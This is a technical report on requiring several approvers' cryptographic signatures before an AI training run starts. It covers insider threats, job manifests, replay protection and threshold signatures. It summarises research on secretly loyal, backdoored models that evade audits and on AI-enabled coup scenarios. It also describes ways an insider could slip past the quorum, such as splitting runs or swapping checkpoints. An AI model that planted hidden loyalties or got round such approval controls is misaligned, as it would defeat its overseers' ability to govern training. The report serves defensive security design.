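# Requiring several cryptographic signatures to start an AI training run

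## What a quorum of signatures is meant to prevent

Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are sets of machines with specialised chips (accelerators, mostly GPUs) that work together as one system. Usually, one employee with the right account can start a job on a cluster. With a signature quorum, the cluster would not run a large training job until several approvers, who may be people or institutions, had each cryptographically signed a file describing it. This is meant to stop any one person, however senior, or anyone who has taken over one person's account, from using the company's machines to train a model that nobody else has approved.

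Other fields have used the same technique for years, for instance to guard cryptocurrency wallets and sign software releases. For AI training, however, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways of governing AI through hardware, found no prototype of multiparty control.

### How a training run starts

A training run is a large computing job that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. The person or program that submits it is the launcher. The launcher sends a job file to the scheduler, the software that divides the cluster among its users. One common scheduler is Slurm, which, according to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, allocates machines to a user for a period of time, starts and monitors the work on them, and manages the queue of waiting jobs. Much of this requires no human involvement. *Scalable Engine and the Performance of Different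 LLM Models* (2025) describes a program that reads a template, writes the model's name and the number of GPUs into a Slurm file, and submits it. Slurm then finds the machines and dispatches the job. That program runs finished models, but a training job can be submitted the same way.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a working cluster of 504 GPUs. It has 63 machines with eight GPUs each, 60 of them for training and three spare. A training job consists of a container image (a packaged software environment), libraries, and a configuration that sets details such as the batch size, the length of the text sequences and how the work is split across GPUs. The machines exchange results at every step, so one slow machine stalls the whole run. This dependence makes training easier to control, because the scheduler normally has to allocate hundreds of GPUs together, and software can still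 block the run just before it does.

Usually, the scheduler checks only whether the submitting account may use the requested number of machines for the requested time. It has no record of whether anyone else in the company has agreed to the run or even knows about it.

### What one insider could do

The gravest misuse described in the literature is training a model to have a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines such a model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, without the knowledge of operators, auditors or users. An insider could also train the safety guardrails out of an existing model and keep the result for private use.

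Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, treats both as steps towards a coup. In one of its scenarios, a chief executive orders AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which passes it on to its successors until loyal systems are at work in government and the military. The scenario assumes AI well beyond that of April 2025, when Forethought judged that secretly building such a loyalty into a prominent system would be very difficult because the training took so much technical work. It expected the automation of AI research to remove that obstacle. A large run used to need a team, which served as a partial check because any member could ask questions or refuse to help. If one person can direct AI systems to do the team's work, that check disappears unless someone deliberately restores it, which is perhaps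 the best argument for a formal quorum.

A crude version of the attack already works. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) took open models of three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and trained them further on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The resulting models encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action in favour of one politician, but otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that were not. Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of detecting the loyalty by prompting the models. All five failed every time when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, and the highest success rate when the auditor did know was 17%.

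Inspecting the training data worked better. A language model that rated samples of the data for concern picked out poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as the share fell. This result is more relevant to a quorum, because approvers can examine data before a run starts, while questioning the finished model may reveal nothing. The evidence is limited, because the loyalty was narrow, the models were small by the standards of leading companies, and Lamerton and Roger did not test the methods available to auditors who can look inside a model. Some ways of poisoning data also leave nothing suspicious to read. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an attack that gets past a filter even when the filter has a full description of the attack.

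Banerjee and Aarne describe insiders at both ends of the hierarchy who might pose a threat. Junior engineers have direct access to the training pipeline, the data and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and attract little attention. Executives can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may have influence over the people who review them. Outsiders could also act through insiders' accounts. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional case in which foreign operatives trick staff at an AI company into giving up their credentials. Belfield (2025) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had yet reached the level of security that would probably stop an insider. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), AI models used inside the company increase the damage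 an insider can do.

Forethought concludes that safeguards have to hold against even the most senior insiders, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls for strict rules on access to the training pipeline that bind executives too. One of Forethought's suggestions, that projects using a lot of computing power could need sign-off from more people, is close to a quorum. Forethought concedes that a leader bent on power could remove many such safeguards, but it hopes that removing them will be difficult and conspicuous, and that some people who would seize an easy opportunity won't work to create one.

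A quorum at the start of training doesn't stop every attack. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional case, operatives use their access to learn how the company filters its data, then plant poisoned text in public code repositories, and the company trains on it in a run it has approved. An attacker might instead train a bad model on other machines and later swap it for the good one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend guarding against this swap with signed checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and approval by several people before a model goes into use. Forethought points out that any fine-tuning, meaning brief further training of an existing model, could produce a model that breaks its developer's rules, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time. Fine-tuning was enough to create the loyalty Lamerton and Roger describe, so a quorum rule that covered only the largest runs would have missed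 it.

### Hashes, signatures and the m-of-n rule

The approvers sign a job manifest, a file that lists what a job will run, on which machines, within what limits and until when. To sign it, they first need its hash, a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and with a sound formula nobody can, in practice, construct a second file with the same hash.

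A digital signature depends on two matching keys. The owner keeps the signing key secret, while anyone may have the public key. The owner's device computes the signature from the signing key and the hash of the manifest. Anyone who has the manifest, the signature and the public key can check that they match, and nobody can produce a signature that passes this check without the signing key. A valid signature shows that someone with use of the signing key signed that exact text, but not that the signer read it or was the key's rightful owner.

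A quorum, or m-of-n rule, demands signatures from at least *m* of *n* named approvers. The software or device that applies the rule is the verifier, and the approvers it accepts, together with the value of *m*, make up its trust list. For a manifest *M*, the verifier

1. computes the hash *h* = H(*M*);
2. checks each signature it has received against *h* and the public keys on the trust list;
3. counts the different approvers whose signatures pass, and lets the job start only if the count is at least *m*.

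An approver who signs three times still counts once. (There are also schemes in which the approvers jointly produce a single signature, so that nothing remains to be counted.)

An attacker needs *m* approvals, obtained by theft, fraud or collusion, to force a bad run through. A good run is blocked if *n* − *m* + 1 approvers refuse or fail to answer. With five approvers and *m* = 5, the attacker needs all five approvals, but one absent approver halts the company's training. With *m* = 1, blocking a run takes all five approvers, but one stolen key is enough to start a bad one. With *m* = 3, it takes three approvers either to force a run through or to block one.

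When approval is a ticket or a database entry marked "approved", as it is at many companies, it is only as reliable as the people who can edit the database. They normally include its administrators and anyone who has stolen an administrator's password. Any of them can change "pending" to "approved", or leave the approval alone and change the job it applies to. A signature's validity does not depend on where it is stored. An administrator can delete a signature, which holds up the run, but cannot forge one, and cannot move it to another manifest because the hashes would differ. To start an unapproved run, the administrator would have to tamper with the verifier or its trust list, so the protection depends heavily on who can change those.

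### Where the idea comes from

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES; Critch and Krueger, 2020) includes "shareable execution control" among 29 directions for research. Its simplest example is a computer system that will not execute until several users have entered their passwords. Critch and Krueger were thinking more about rival organisations than about crime within one. If one institute, Alpha, worries about the risks that another, Beta, might take with a new technology, Alpha could give Beta some control over Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for the same control over Beta's. They also warn that the parties might shut the system down so often that it would not be worth sharing, or that somebody might use the power to shut it down as a threat. Signatures on a manifest improve on passwords because they permit only one job, instead of opening the machine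 for whatever its users do next.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) propose dividing a metaphorical "start switch" for AI training among several parties, who would cast digital votes and vetoes on the use of large amounts of computing power. AI chips and their software would run a workload only once all the parties had signed it, so any one party could block it. This is more ambitious than a company's quorum. The lock would sit in the chips themselves, whereas a company can put its own in front of the scheduler, and the parties might be regulators or independent auditors.

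Sastry and colleagues call their proposal speculative and say that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. Shared control makes it harder for one actor to impose a danger on everyone, but it also gives each veto holder great power. Sastry and colleagues note that vetoes have blocked desirable projects before. Approvers also need to know enough about a run to judge it, and some of that information may be a trade secret.

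One precedent cited for this requirement is the permissive action link, a security system that requires several authorised people to act before a nuclear weapon can be unlocked for use. It shows that a state has been willing to build such a rule into the equipment itself to prevent both error and malice. The comparison is less helpful for understanding the judgement that approvers of a training run must make. The people who unlock a weapon know what it does and have to decide whether the order is genuine. But a cluster may do harmless work one day and dangerous work the next on the same chips, and its approvers have to tell the difference from a description that somebody else has written.

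### Five approvers, three signatures

From here on, this report uses a fictional laboratory as its example. The laboratory owns one large cluster and has five approvers: the head of research, the head of security, the head of the safety team, the manager of the cluster, and a board member who is not on the staff. Three of the five must sign before a large training run can start. The chief executive has no vote, but four of the five approvers work for the chief executive.

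Suppose an engineer wants to train the laboratory's newest model further on a new set of data. As launcher, the engineer writes a manifest that includes the hash of the data and sends it to all five approvers. The head of research, the head of safety and the cluster manager sign it. The verifier finds three valid signatures from three different approvers and releases the job to the scheduler. If a thief with the engineer's password swaps in other data, its hash will not match the one in the manifest, and a verifier that checks the data will reject the job. If the thief also changes the manifest to match the new data, the three signatures will no longer match the manifest. The chief executive can order the engineer to submit any job but, like the thief, cannot produce any approver's signature.

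The arrangement can fail at four points: the text being signed, the keys, the verifier and the approvers. The manifest may omit something important, or the screen may show an approver something other than what the key is signing. A thief who can use three of the keys doesn't need the approvers. Anyone who can replace the verifier, or add names to its trust list, can start a run without any genuine approval. Three approvers may be careless or colluding, and in this laboratory they may also be afraid for their jobs.

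## What the job manifest says and how long an approval lasts

After the approvers sign, somebody can still change anything the manifest leaves out. If it specifies the training data but not the starting checkpoint, a thief can keep the approved data and train a different model on it. A complete manifest covers everything that shapes the trained model, and also sets how much computing power the job may use and when. There is no known prototype, so the manifest below is an illustration that draws on formats companies already use to sign software and finished AI models.

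### A sample manifest

The engineer in the fictional laboratory wants to train the newest model further on new data, using 10,000 accelerators for 30 days. That comes to 10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million accelerator-hours. The manifest might read as follows, with the hashes and the one-time number cut short:

```json
{
  "run_id": "lab-2027-003",
  "purpose": "Improve the newest model at mathematics",
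  "launcher": "engineer-17",
  "code": "sha256:4be1...",
  "container_image": "sha256:a07c...",
  "configuration": "sha256:19d3...",
  "data_list": "sha256:c85e...",
  "starting_checkpoint": "sha256:7f20...",
  "cluster": "cluster-1",
  "max_accelerators": 10000,
  "max_accelerator_hours": 7200000,
  "may_vary": {
    "learning_rate": [0.00001, 0.0001],
    "max_percent_of_batches_skipped": 1
  },
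  "start_not_before": "2027-01-11T00:00:00Z",
  "start_not_after": "2027-01-18T00:00:00Z",
  "expires": "2027-02-24T00:00:00Z",
  "one_time_number": "e3b7...",
  "approval_rule": "large-runs-v4"
}
```

The run identifier is a label for conversations and logs, and no security check should depend on it. The purpose is written for people to judge, because no program can tell whether a job will really improve a model's mathematics, for example. Approvers can ask whether the data and the amount of computing fit the purpose, and an investigator can later compare the purpose with the resulting model. The manifest names the launcher so that other accounts can't use the approval and approvers know whom to question.

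Five hashes fix the content of the run. The container image and configuration need hashes as well as the training code, because changing a library or setting can also alter the result. The data list contains the name and hash of every data file, so its own hash fixes all the data. The starting checkpoint needs a hash because the engineer is adding to an existing model, which could already have a hidden loyalty. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the training data during the run by attempting tasks, so that data doesn't exist when the approvers sign. In that case, the manifest can fix only the tasks and the program that grades the attempts.

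Hashing files this large one after another is slow, so CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a separate hash for each file of a large model, or for each portion of a very large file, so that the hashing can run in parallel. The signer then signs the whole list of hashes once. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that signing each file separately would let people mix signed files that were never meant to go together. An approver who has signed the code for one run and the data for another has not approved using them together. Red Hat also shows that verification fails after someone deletes the configuration file from a signed copy of a small IBM language model.

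The manifest caps both the number of accelerators and the accelerator-hours, because 7.2 million accelerator-hours could also be 1,000 accelerators running for 300 days. The cap on hours has to include time lost to failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. Even at that rate, failures would use up 216,000 of the laboratory's 7.2 million accelerator-hours.

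The start window gives the engineer a week in which to begin. By the expiry date the job must have stopped, and the date in the sample allows 30 days from the last possible start plus a week for delays. Without these dates, somebody could keep a set of signatures and use them months later, when the approvers know more about the model or have left the company. (The thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency platform Drift in 2026 relied on approvals that they had collected in advance.)

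The one-time number is a long random value that appears in no other manifest, and the verifier uses it to recognise an approval it has already accepted. The last field gives the version of the approval rule. Suppose two approvers sign, expecting a third to review the data, and the laboratory then lowers its quorum from three to two. If the signatures were not tied to a specific version of the rule, the run could now start without the third review.

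### From file to signature

Two manifests with the same content can have different hashes. An extra space, a different order of fields, or a learning rate written as 1e-5 instead of 0.00001 changes the bytes of the file and therefore the hash. If the engineer's text editor reformats the file after two approvers have signed it, their signatures no longer match, even though the content is the same.

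Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, define one standard byte form for files written in JSON, the notation of the sample. The software removes spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name at every level, writes each number and string in one fixed way, and stores the result in UTF-8, a common encoding of characters as bytes. The sample then begins:

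```
{"approval_rule":"large-runs-v4","cluster":"cluster-1","code":"sha256:4be1...",
```

Lists keep their order, which suits a data list because the order of the data can affect training. No field name may appear twice, because some programs keep the first of two duplicates and others keep the last. If the limit appeared twice, an approver's screen could show 7.2 million accelerator-hours while the verifier read 72 million. The manifest stores very long whole numbers, including the one-time number, as text in quotation marks because many programs would otherwise round them.

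The launcher's software puts the manifest into this form, computes its hash with a standard function such as SHA-256, and sends the file to the approvers. Each approver's device recomputes the hash from the file instead of relying on the one it received, then signs.

Signing anything less precise gives weaker protection. If the approvers sign only the name "lab-2027-003", whoever controls the database that links names to jobs can change the job without invalidating the signatures. If they sign a request such as "train the newest model on the new data", hundreds of jobs would fit it, and somebody has to decide whether the submitted job is one of them. A verifier can compare hashes and numbers, but it cannot reliably make that judgement. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) makes the same distinction in a system, still under construction, that checks the actions of AI agents against signed permissions.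 The permissions may contain only simple tests, such as equality, list membership or a numeric range, and no language model takes part in the decision.

A signature fixes the hashes that the manifest describes and does not itself show that this code is what executes.

### The in-toto statement and its envelope

The laboratory can put all of these fields in an existing file format from in-toto, a framework for signed claims about how people produced a piece of software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four parts of a statement: the version of the format, a list of files with their hashes (the subject), the type of claim, and the claim itself (the predicate). The laboratory could list its code, container image, configuration, data list and starting checkpoint as subjects and put the limits, dates and other fields in the predicate. It would define its own claim type, meaning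 "approval to train". Using in-toto statements to permit a training run would be new, but CoSAI recommends them for signing finished models, and NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC catalogue with a signature of this kind since March 2025.

Some of in-toto's defaults are too lenient for this purpose. A program that reads a statement must ignore fields it doesn't recognise, unless the claim type specifies otherwise. An old verifier could therefore skip a newly added limit and let the job start, so the laboratory's claim type should require verifiers to reject unknown fields. When a statement gives hashes of one file from several hash functions, a match on any one of them is enough. An attacker would need to defeat only the weakest function, so the laboratory should accept only a single strong one. In-toto also matches files purely by hash, and their names are optional. If a manifest lists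 both the model to be trained and a second model for comparison, the verifier must check that each hash belongs to the right role, or somebody could swap the two models.

The usual envelope for such a statement is DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. It holds the statement, the type of content and a list of signatures. Under *DSSE Protocol* (2024), each approver signs this string:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json L statement
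```

Here 28 is the length of the type name in bytes and *L* is the length of the statement. The lengths show where the type ends and the statement begins, so nobody can move text from one to the other without invalidating the signature. Including the type prevents a signature on another kind of document from passing as a signature on an in-toto statement. The claim type inside the statement then distinguishes permission to train from other statements by the same signer, such as a test report.

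DSSE also supports an m-of-n rule and counts each trusted public key only once. Each signature can carry a label identifying the key that made it, but the label is unsigned, and the verifier may use it only to find the right key faster. The Go library *dsse* (pkg.go.dev, 2025) includes a verifier with an adjustable threshold, so programmers can use existing code for the counting.

DSSE signs whatever bytes it receives, so it works without RFC 8785. Some developers prefer to avoid a standard byte form altogether, and Google Summer of Code's *in-toto*, a project description, gives security as the reason for moving in-toto away from one. The concern is that a program using RFC 8785 parses the file before checking the signature, and so processes text that may come from an attacker, whereas a program using DSSE checks the signature first. The laboratory can get the benefits of both if the launcher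 converts the manifest to RFC 8785 form once and everyone afterwards signs, checks and uses those exact bytes. Approvers can still rebuild the file from its fields and compare hashes.

The exact bytes also matter when the verifier extracts the job. If it checks one copy of the manifest and then opens the envelope again to extract the job, it may extract something it never checked, and DSSE forbids this. CoSAI similarly recommends checking the files themselves as close as possible to their use, ideally just before a program loads them into memory. With an earlier check, somebody could replace a file after its hash has been verified.

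### Using an approval only once

A signed manifest can't show whether somebody has already used it. The signature check depends only on the manifest, the signatures and the trust list, so a manifest that passes once will pass again if none of them change. A thief with copies of all three signatures could resubmit the job and train a second model with another 7.2 million accelerator-hours.

To prevent such a replay, the verifier must store the one-time number of every approval it accepts and reject any approval whose number is already stored. It must look up and store the number in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, if two requests with the same number arrive at the same moment, the verifier could check both before storing the number and accept both.

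Two copies of the verifier that do not share a record of used approvals can each accept the same approval once. TLS 1.3, a protocol for encrypting connections, has a similar problem. It lets a returning client send "early data" in its first message, which an eavesdropper can record and send again. The RFC Editor's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* requires each server instance to accept the same early data at most once, which still permits as many replays as there are instances. If servers cannot keep one consistent store, the best protection is to make a single storage zone responsible for each ticket (the token that lets a client resume a connection) and refuse early data for that ticket everywhere else.

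The cluster field can serve the same purpose. If the laboratory builds a second cluster with its own verifier, that verifier will reject a manifest that names the first cluster. A backup verifier for the same cluster would not reject the manifest on this basis, so it must share the record.

To detect a reused approval, the verifier should store the signed one-time number rather than a hash of the whole envelope. If all five approvers have signed, a thief can choose three of the five signatures in ten ways, and each choice gives an envelope with a different hash but the same one-time number. TLS servers likewise have to recognise duplicates by parts of the message that they have validated, because an attacker could alter the other parts to make a copy look new.

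Dates cannot replace the record of used numbers, because a copy sent within the start window passes the same date check as the original. In TLS, the gap left by clock errors could admit billions of replays. Dates limit how long a busy web server must remember old messages, but a laboratory that starts a few dozen large runs a year can keep every number permanently. Losing the record is a greater risk for the laboratory, since a verifier restored from last week's backup has no record of the approvals it has accepted since then. A restarted TLS server should refuse early data until its recording window no longer overlaps the time of the restart. The laboratory could instead reject every approval signed before the restoration and ask for new signatures. It also has to protect the verifier's clock, because anyone who can set it back can make an expired approval valid again.

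Approvers may change their minds before a run starts, but deleting their signatures won't cancel the approval if someone has kept a copy. The verifier can cancel it by marking its number as used. In Racioppi's design, the person who gave a permission signs its withdrawal, and the system won't act if its list of withdrawals is older than a set limit. Without that limit, an attacker could keep a cancelled permission working by blocking updates to the list.

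### Restarts, changes and extensions

A large training run rarely goes from start to finish without interruption, and engineers often alter it on the way. The laboratory could treat the common cases like this:

| Event | New signatures? |
|---|---|
| Replacing a faulty machine with another in the same cluster | No |
| Restarting from a checkpoint that the run itself saved | No |
| Changing the learning rate or skipping batches within the signed bounds | No |
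| Going back to an earlier version of the code that the approvers signed | No |
| Changing the code, container image, data or fixed settings | Yes |
| Adding accelerators or accelerator-hours, or moving the expiry date | Yes |
| Starting a new run from the finished checkpoint | Yes |

One approval has to cover a run's restarts after crashes, because there are too many for signers to review each one carefully. Wan and colleagues cite a figure from Meta of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 10,000 accelerators would have one about every four and a half hours, or roughly 160 in 30 days.

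The verifier can do this by opening a record when it first accepts the manifest. The record holds the accelerator-hours used so far and the hashes of the checkpoints the run has saved. A restart may go ahead if the code, data and other fixed files still match, the checkpoint is on the record, hours remain and the expiry date has not passed. The hours must add up across restarts, or every crash would reset the allowance of 7.2 million accelerator-hours. The engineer must also be unable to add checkpoints to the record by hand, since a thief could then register a doctored one. The signed checkpoints that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would help here.

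Restarts are also a convenient time to change the code. ByteDance's system can hold an engineer's changes until the next failure and apply them when the job restarts. It can also make a "hot update", which changes the code while the job keeps its machines. A verifier that runs only when the scheduler allocates machines would miss a hot update, so the software that restarts the training program also has to call the verifier.

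ByteDance's figures suggest that this strictness would be burdensome. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 deliberate restarts to change code or data, which made up 17.3% of all recorded incidents. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days because of both failures and deliberate changes. Planned changes are easier to handle. Wan and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which pretraining passes through up to five stages, with changes to the code, the data mixture and the number of machines along the way. A manifest could list the hashes and limits for each stage in advance. Urgent corrections to the code would still need three signatures, and the laboratory would have to wait for them or run the old version.

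**A changed learning rate.** The learning rate controls how far each step of training moves the weights. Engineers may adjust it, or skip a troublesome batch of data, when the model's error suddenly jumps. If the hashed configuration included the learning rate, each adjustment would need a new quorum. The sample leaves it out of that file and permits any value from 0.00001 to 0.0001, so the approvers are in effect approving every run in that range and should be content with all of them. The limit on skipped batches is tight because an engineer who could skip any amount of data could choose which of the approved data the model learned from. Even narrow bounds do not rule out abuse, and Racioppi concedes that someone can misuse a permission while meeting all its conditions.

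Suppose the engineer asks on day 25 for ten extra days, which would add 2.4 million accelerator-hours. The engineer writes an amendment that contains the hash of the original manifest, a new total of 9.6 million accelerator-hours, a new expiry date and a new one-time number. Three approvers then sign it. The amendment states the new total rather than the increase so that a verifier that processes it twice by mistake will still stop the job at 9.6 million. If the signatures come late, the job can save a checkpoint and wait.

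Training a finished model further, even briefly, needs a new manifest that lists the finished checkpoint as the starting point. The short fine-tuning that Lamerton and Roger used was enough to create a secret loyalty, so even a short follow-on run should not be treated as a continuation of the approved one. Racioppi's rule for passing on permissions leads to the same conclusion. Under that rule, the holder of a permission may issue another only if the new one is no wider in scope, no longer in duration and no weaker in human oversight. A run with a new starting checkpoint and new data is outside the original scope.

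The same rule might let approvers sign one broad manifest for a series of experiments, from which a team leader could issue smaller permits. The permits would have to share one allowance of hours, because ten permits that each carried the full limit would allow ten times the approved hours. Racioppi lists how quotas interact with delegation as an open design question.

**A large run split into small jobs.** If the laboratory requires a quorum only above 100,000 accelerator-hours, the engineer could split the 7.2-million-hour run into 72 jobs of exactly 100,000 hours, each starting from the previous job's saved checkpoint, without notifying any approver. The verifier could add up the hours along the chain of checkpoints, but changing a single weight gives a checkpoint a new hash and breaks the chain. The verifier would therefore have to refuse checkpoints of unknown origin, even for small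 jobs. The engineer might also train several copies in parallel and average their weights to keep each chain short.

A cap on the total number of accelerators used by unapproved jobs is harder to evade, because it applies no matter who submits the jobs or how they are related. If unapproved jobs may use at most 5% of the 10,000 accelerators at any time, the full run would take 600 days without approval. The cap would still leave 360,000 accelerator-hours a month, far more than fine-tuning on Lamerton and Roger's scale requires. To catch fine-tuning jobs that small, the laboratory would have to require signatures for small runs that start from its most capable models.

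## Separate signatures and threshold signatures

The laboratory's three approvals can reach the verifier in two forms. Each approver can make an ordinary signature with their own key, and the verifier counts the signatures. Alternatively, three approvers can jointly produce one threshold signature with a key that none of them holds alone. For a company approving its own training runs, separate signatures are usually better, mainly because they show who approved what. Threshold signatures suit equipment that can check only one signature.

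### Counting separate signatures

The verifier needs a trust list that says which keys belong to which person:

```json
{
  "approval_rule": "large-runs-v4",
  "quorum": 3,
  "approvers": {
    "person-1": ["key-A"],
    "person-2": ["key-B", "key-B-spare"],
    "person-3": ["key-C"],
    "person-4": ["key-D"],
    "person-5": ["key-E"]
  }
}
```

When a signed manifest arrives, the verifier

1. rebuilds the string that the approvers signed from the exact bytes it received;
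2. tests each signature against the public keys on the list and discards any that match none of them;
3. replaces each matching key with the name of its owner and strikes out repeated names;
4. refuses the job unless at least three names remain;
5. checks the manifest's rule version, cluster, dates and one-time number, and releases the job if all are in order.

Step 3 matters because a person may have two keys. Person-2, the head of security, keeps a spare in a safe in case the first one breaks. The DSSE rule counts each public key once, so on its own it would treat signatures from both keys as two approvals, and the head of security would need only one colleague to start a run. The list names people rather than posts because one person may also hold two posts. If the head of security stands in as head of safety for a month, the two posts still provide only one person's judgement. The verifier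 cannot detect somebody who has enrolled under two names, so whoever adds a key to the list has to check in person whose it is.

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) tested a comparable gate for robots that take their plans from a language model. An operator signs a mission, and the gate rejects any action outside it. In 109 of 240 trials, the models followed a planted instruction to deviate from the mission, and the gate stopped all 109 actions. They also prove that an attacker who lacks the required keys has a negligible chance of meeting the gate's rule for missions that need several approvals. They warn that sound signatures can't make up for a badly written mission, and the same is true of a manifest.

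### Splitting a key into shares

With a threshold signature, the verifier checks one signature against one public key. Each approver holds a share of the matching signing key, usually produced by Shamir secret sharing. It is mathematically infeasible for fewer than three approvers to produce a valid signature, so the verifier doesn't need to count approvals.

Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves its slope open. Suppose a dealer wants to split the secret 5 among three people so that any two can recover it. The dealer works modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that 20 becomes 3. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

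```
f(x) = 5 + 3x   (modulo 17)
```

The secret is the line's height at zero, f(0) = 5. The three people receive the heights at 1, 2 and 3, so their shares are 8, 11 and 14.

Persons 1 and 3 can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on who takes part:

```
λ₁ = 3 / (3 − 1) = 3/2  = 3 × 9 = 27 = 10   (modulo 17)
λ₃ = 1 / (1 − 3) = −1/2 = −9         = 8    (modulo 17)

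10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192 = 11 × 17 + 5, which leaves 5
```

(Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 9 here, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17.) Person 1 alone learns nothing about the secret from the share 8. For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one slope gives a line that passes through 8 at *x* = 1, so all seventeen secrets remain equally likely.

For an *m*-of-*n* rule, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *m* − 1. The laboratory's 3-of-5 rule therefore needs a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems replace 17 with a prime of about 76 digits, so nobody can find the secret by trying every value.

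The simplest way to use the shares is for three approvers to send them to a server, which rebuilds the key, signs the manifest and erases the key. This protects the key in storage, since a thief who breaks into one approver's safe gets only a share that is useless on its own. But during any approval the whole key is in the server's memory, and anyone who controls the server then can copy it. With the copy, they can sign any manifest without an approver, and the verifier cannot tell these signatures from genuine ones. The server's administrator would therefore have much the same power as someone who can change "pending" to "approved" in a database.

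Threshold signature schemes avoid this by letting several parties use a key "without ever reconstructing" it (ICMC, *Threshold Cryptography*, 2026, conference talk).

### How FROST produces one signature

The best documented threshold signature scheme is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591). It produces Schnorr signatures, a common type whose formula contains the signing key only in a simple product, so several people can each compute part of a signature and then add the parts together.

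FROST works with points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two points, and anyone can add a point *B* to itself *k* times to get *k*·*B*. Going backwards, from *k*·*B* to *k*, is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the security of FROST depends on its being infeasible. The symbols are as follows:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | a fixed point that everybody knows |
| s and P = s·B | the joint signing key, which nobody holds, and its public key |
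| sᵢ and Pᵢ = sᵢ·B | approver *i*'s share of *s*, and the public value that matches it |
| M | the message to sign, here the manifest |
| dᵢ and eᵢ | two random secrets (nonces) that approver *i* uses once |
| Dᵢ = dᵢ·B and Eᵢ = eᵢ·B | public commitments to those two secrets |
| ρᵢ | the binding factor, a hash of *P*, *M*, everybody's commitments and the number *i* |
| R | the sum of Dⱼ + ρⱼ·Eⱼ over all approvers *j* who are signing |
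| c | the challenge, a hash of *R*, *P* and *M* |
| λᵢ | approver *i*'s Shamir weight among the approvers who are signing |
| zᵢ | approver *i*'s response |

**Key generation** happens once. Each of the five approvers gets a share sᵢ = f(i), where f is a secret polynomial with f(0) = s. The verifier receives *P*.

In round one, each of the three approvers who will sign picks dᵢ and eᵢ at random, keeps them secret, and sends Dᵢ and Eᵢ to a coordinator, a program that passes messages between the approvers.

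**In round two,** the coordinator sends all three the manifest and the full list of commitments. Each approver's device confirms that its own commitments are on the list, computes ρᵢ, *R*, *c* and λᵢ, and returns

```
zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c
```

It then erases dᵢ and eᵢ. The coordinator adds the three responses to get *z*, and the signature is the pair (*R*, *z*). The verifier accepts it if

```
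z·B = R + c·P
```

The check works because the weighted shares λᵢ·sᵢ add up to *s*, exactly as they did in the example modulo 17. That example can also show a signature. Persons 1 and 3 sign with the shares 8 and 14. Let their secrets be d₁ = 2, e₁ = 3, d₃ = 4 and e₃ = 1, and suppose that the hashes come out as ρ₁ = 5, ρ₃ = 6 and c = 7. Then

```
z₁ = 2 + 3×5 + 10×8×7 = 577 = 16   (modulo 17)
z₃ = 4 + 1×6 + 8×14×7 = 794 = 12   (modulo 17)
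z  = 16 + 12 = 28 = 11             (modulo 17)
```

The combined nonce is 2 + 15 + 4 + 6 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. One person using that nonce and the whole key, 5, would have computed 10 + 7 × 5 = 45, which is also 11 modulo 17. The exchange gave the same result without anyone in it ever having the whole key.

The first two terms of the response hide the third. Without them, anyone could recover the share by dividing zᵢ by λᵢ·c. The binding factor ties each response to one manifest and one list of commitments, so an attacker can't combine responses from several signing sessions into a forgery, as was possible with some earlier threshold schemes.

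The nonces must never be used twice. Three responses made with the same dᵢ and eᵢ give three linear equations in three unknowns, and anyone who sees them can normally solve for the share sᵢ. Ordinary Ed25519 signatures avoid bad random numbers by deriving the nonce from the key and the message, but Connolly and colleagues forbid this in FROST because other participants could exploit it to recover the key. FROST therefore derives each nonce from fresh randomness and the share. Restoring an approver's device from a backup made between the two rounds is dangerous because it would bring back nonces that the device has already used.

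### What a dishonest approver can do

An attacker who controls the coordinator and up to *m* − 1 approvers still can't forge a FROST signature. At the laboratory, two corrupt approvers and a corrupt coordinator can't produce a signature or learn the other three shares from the messages exchanged.

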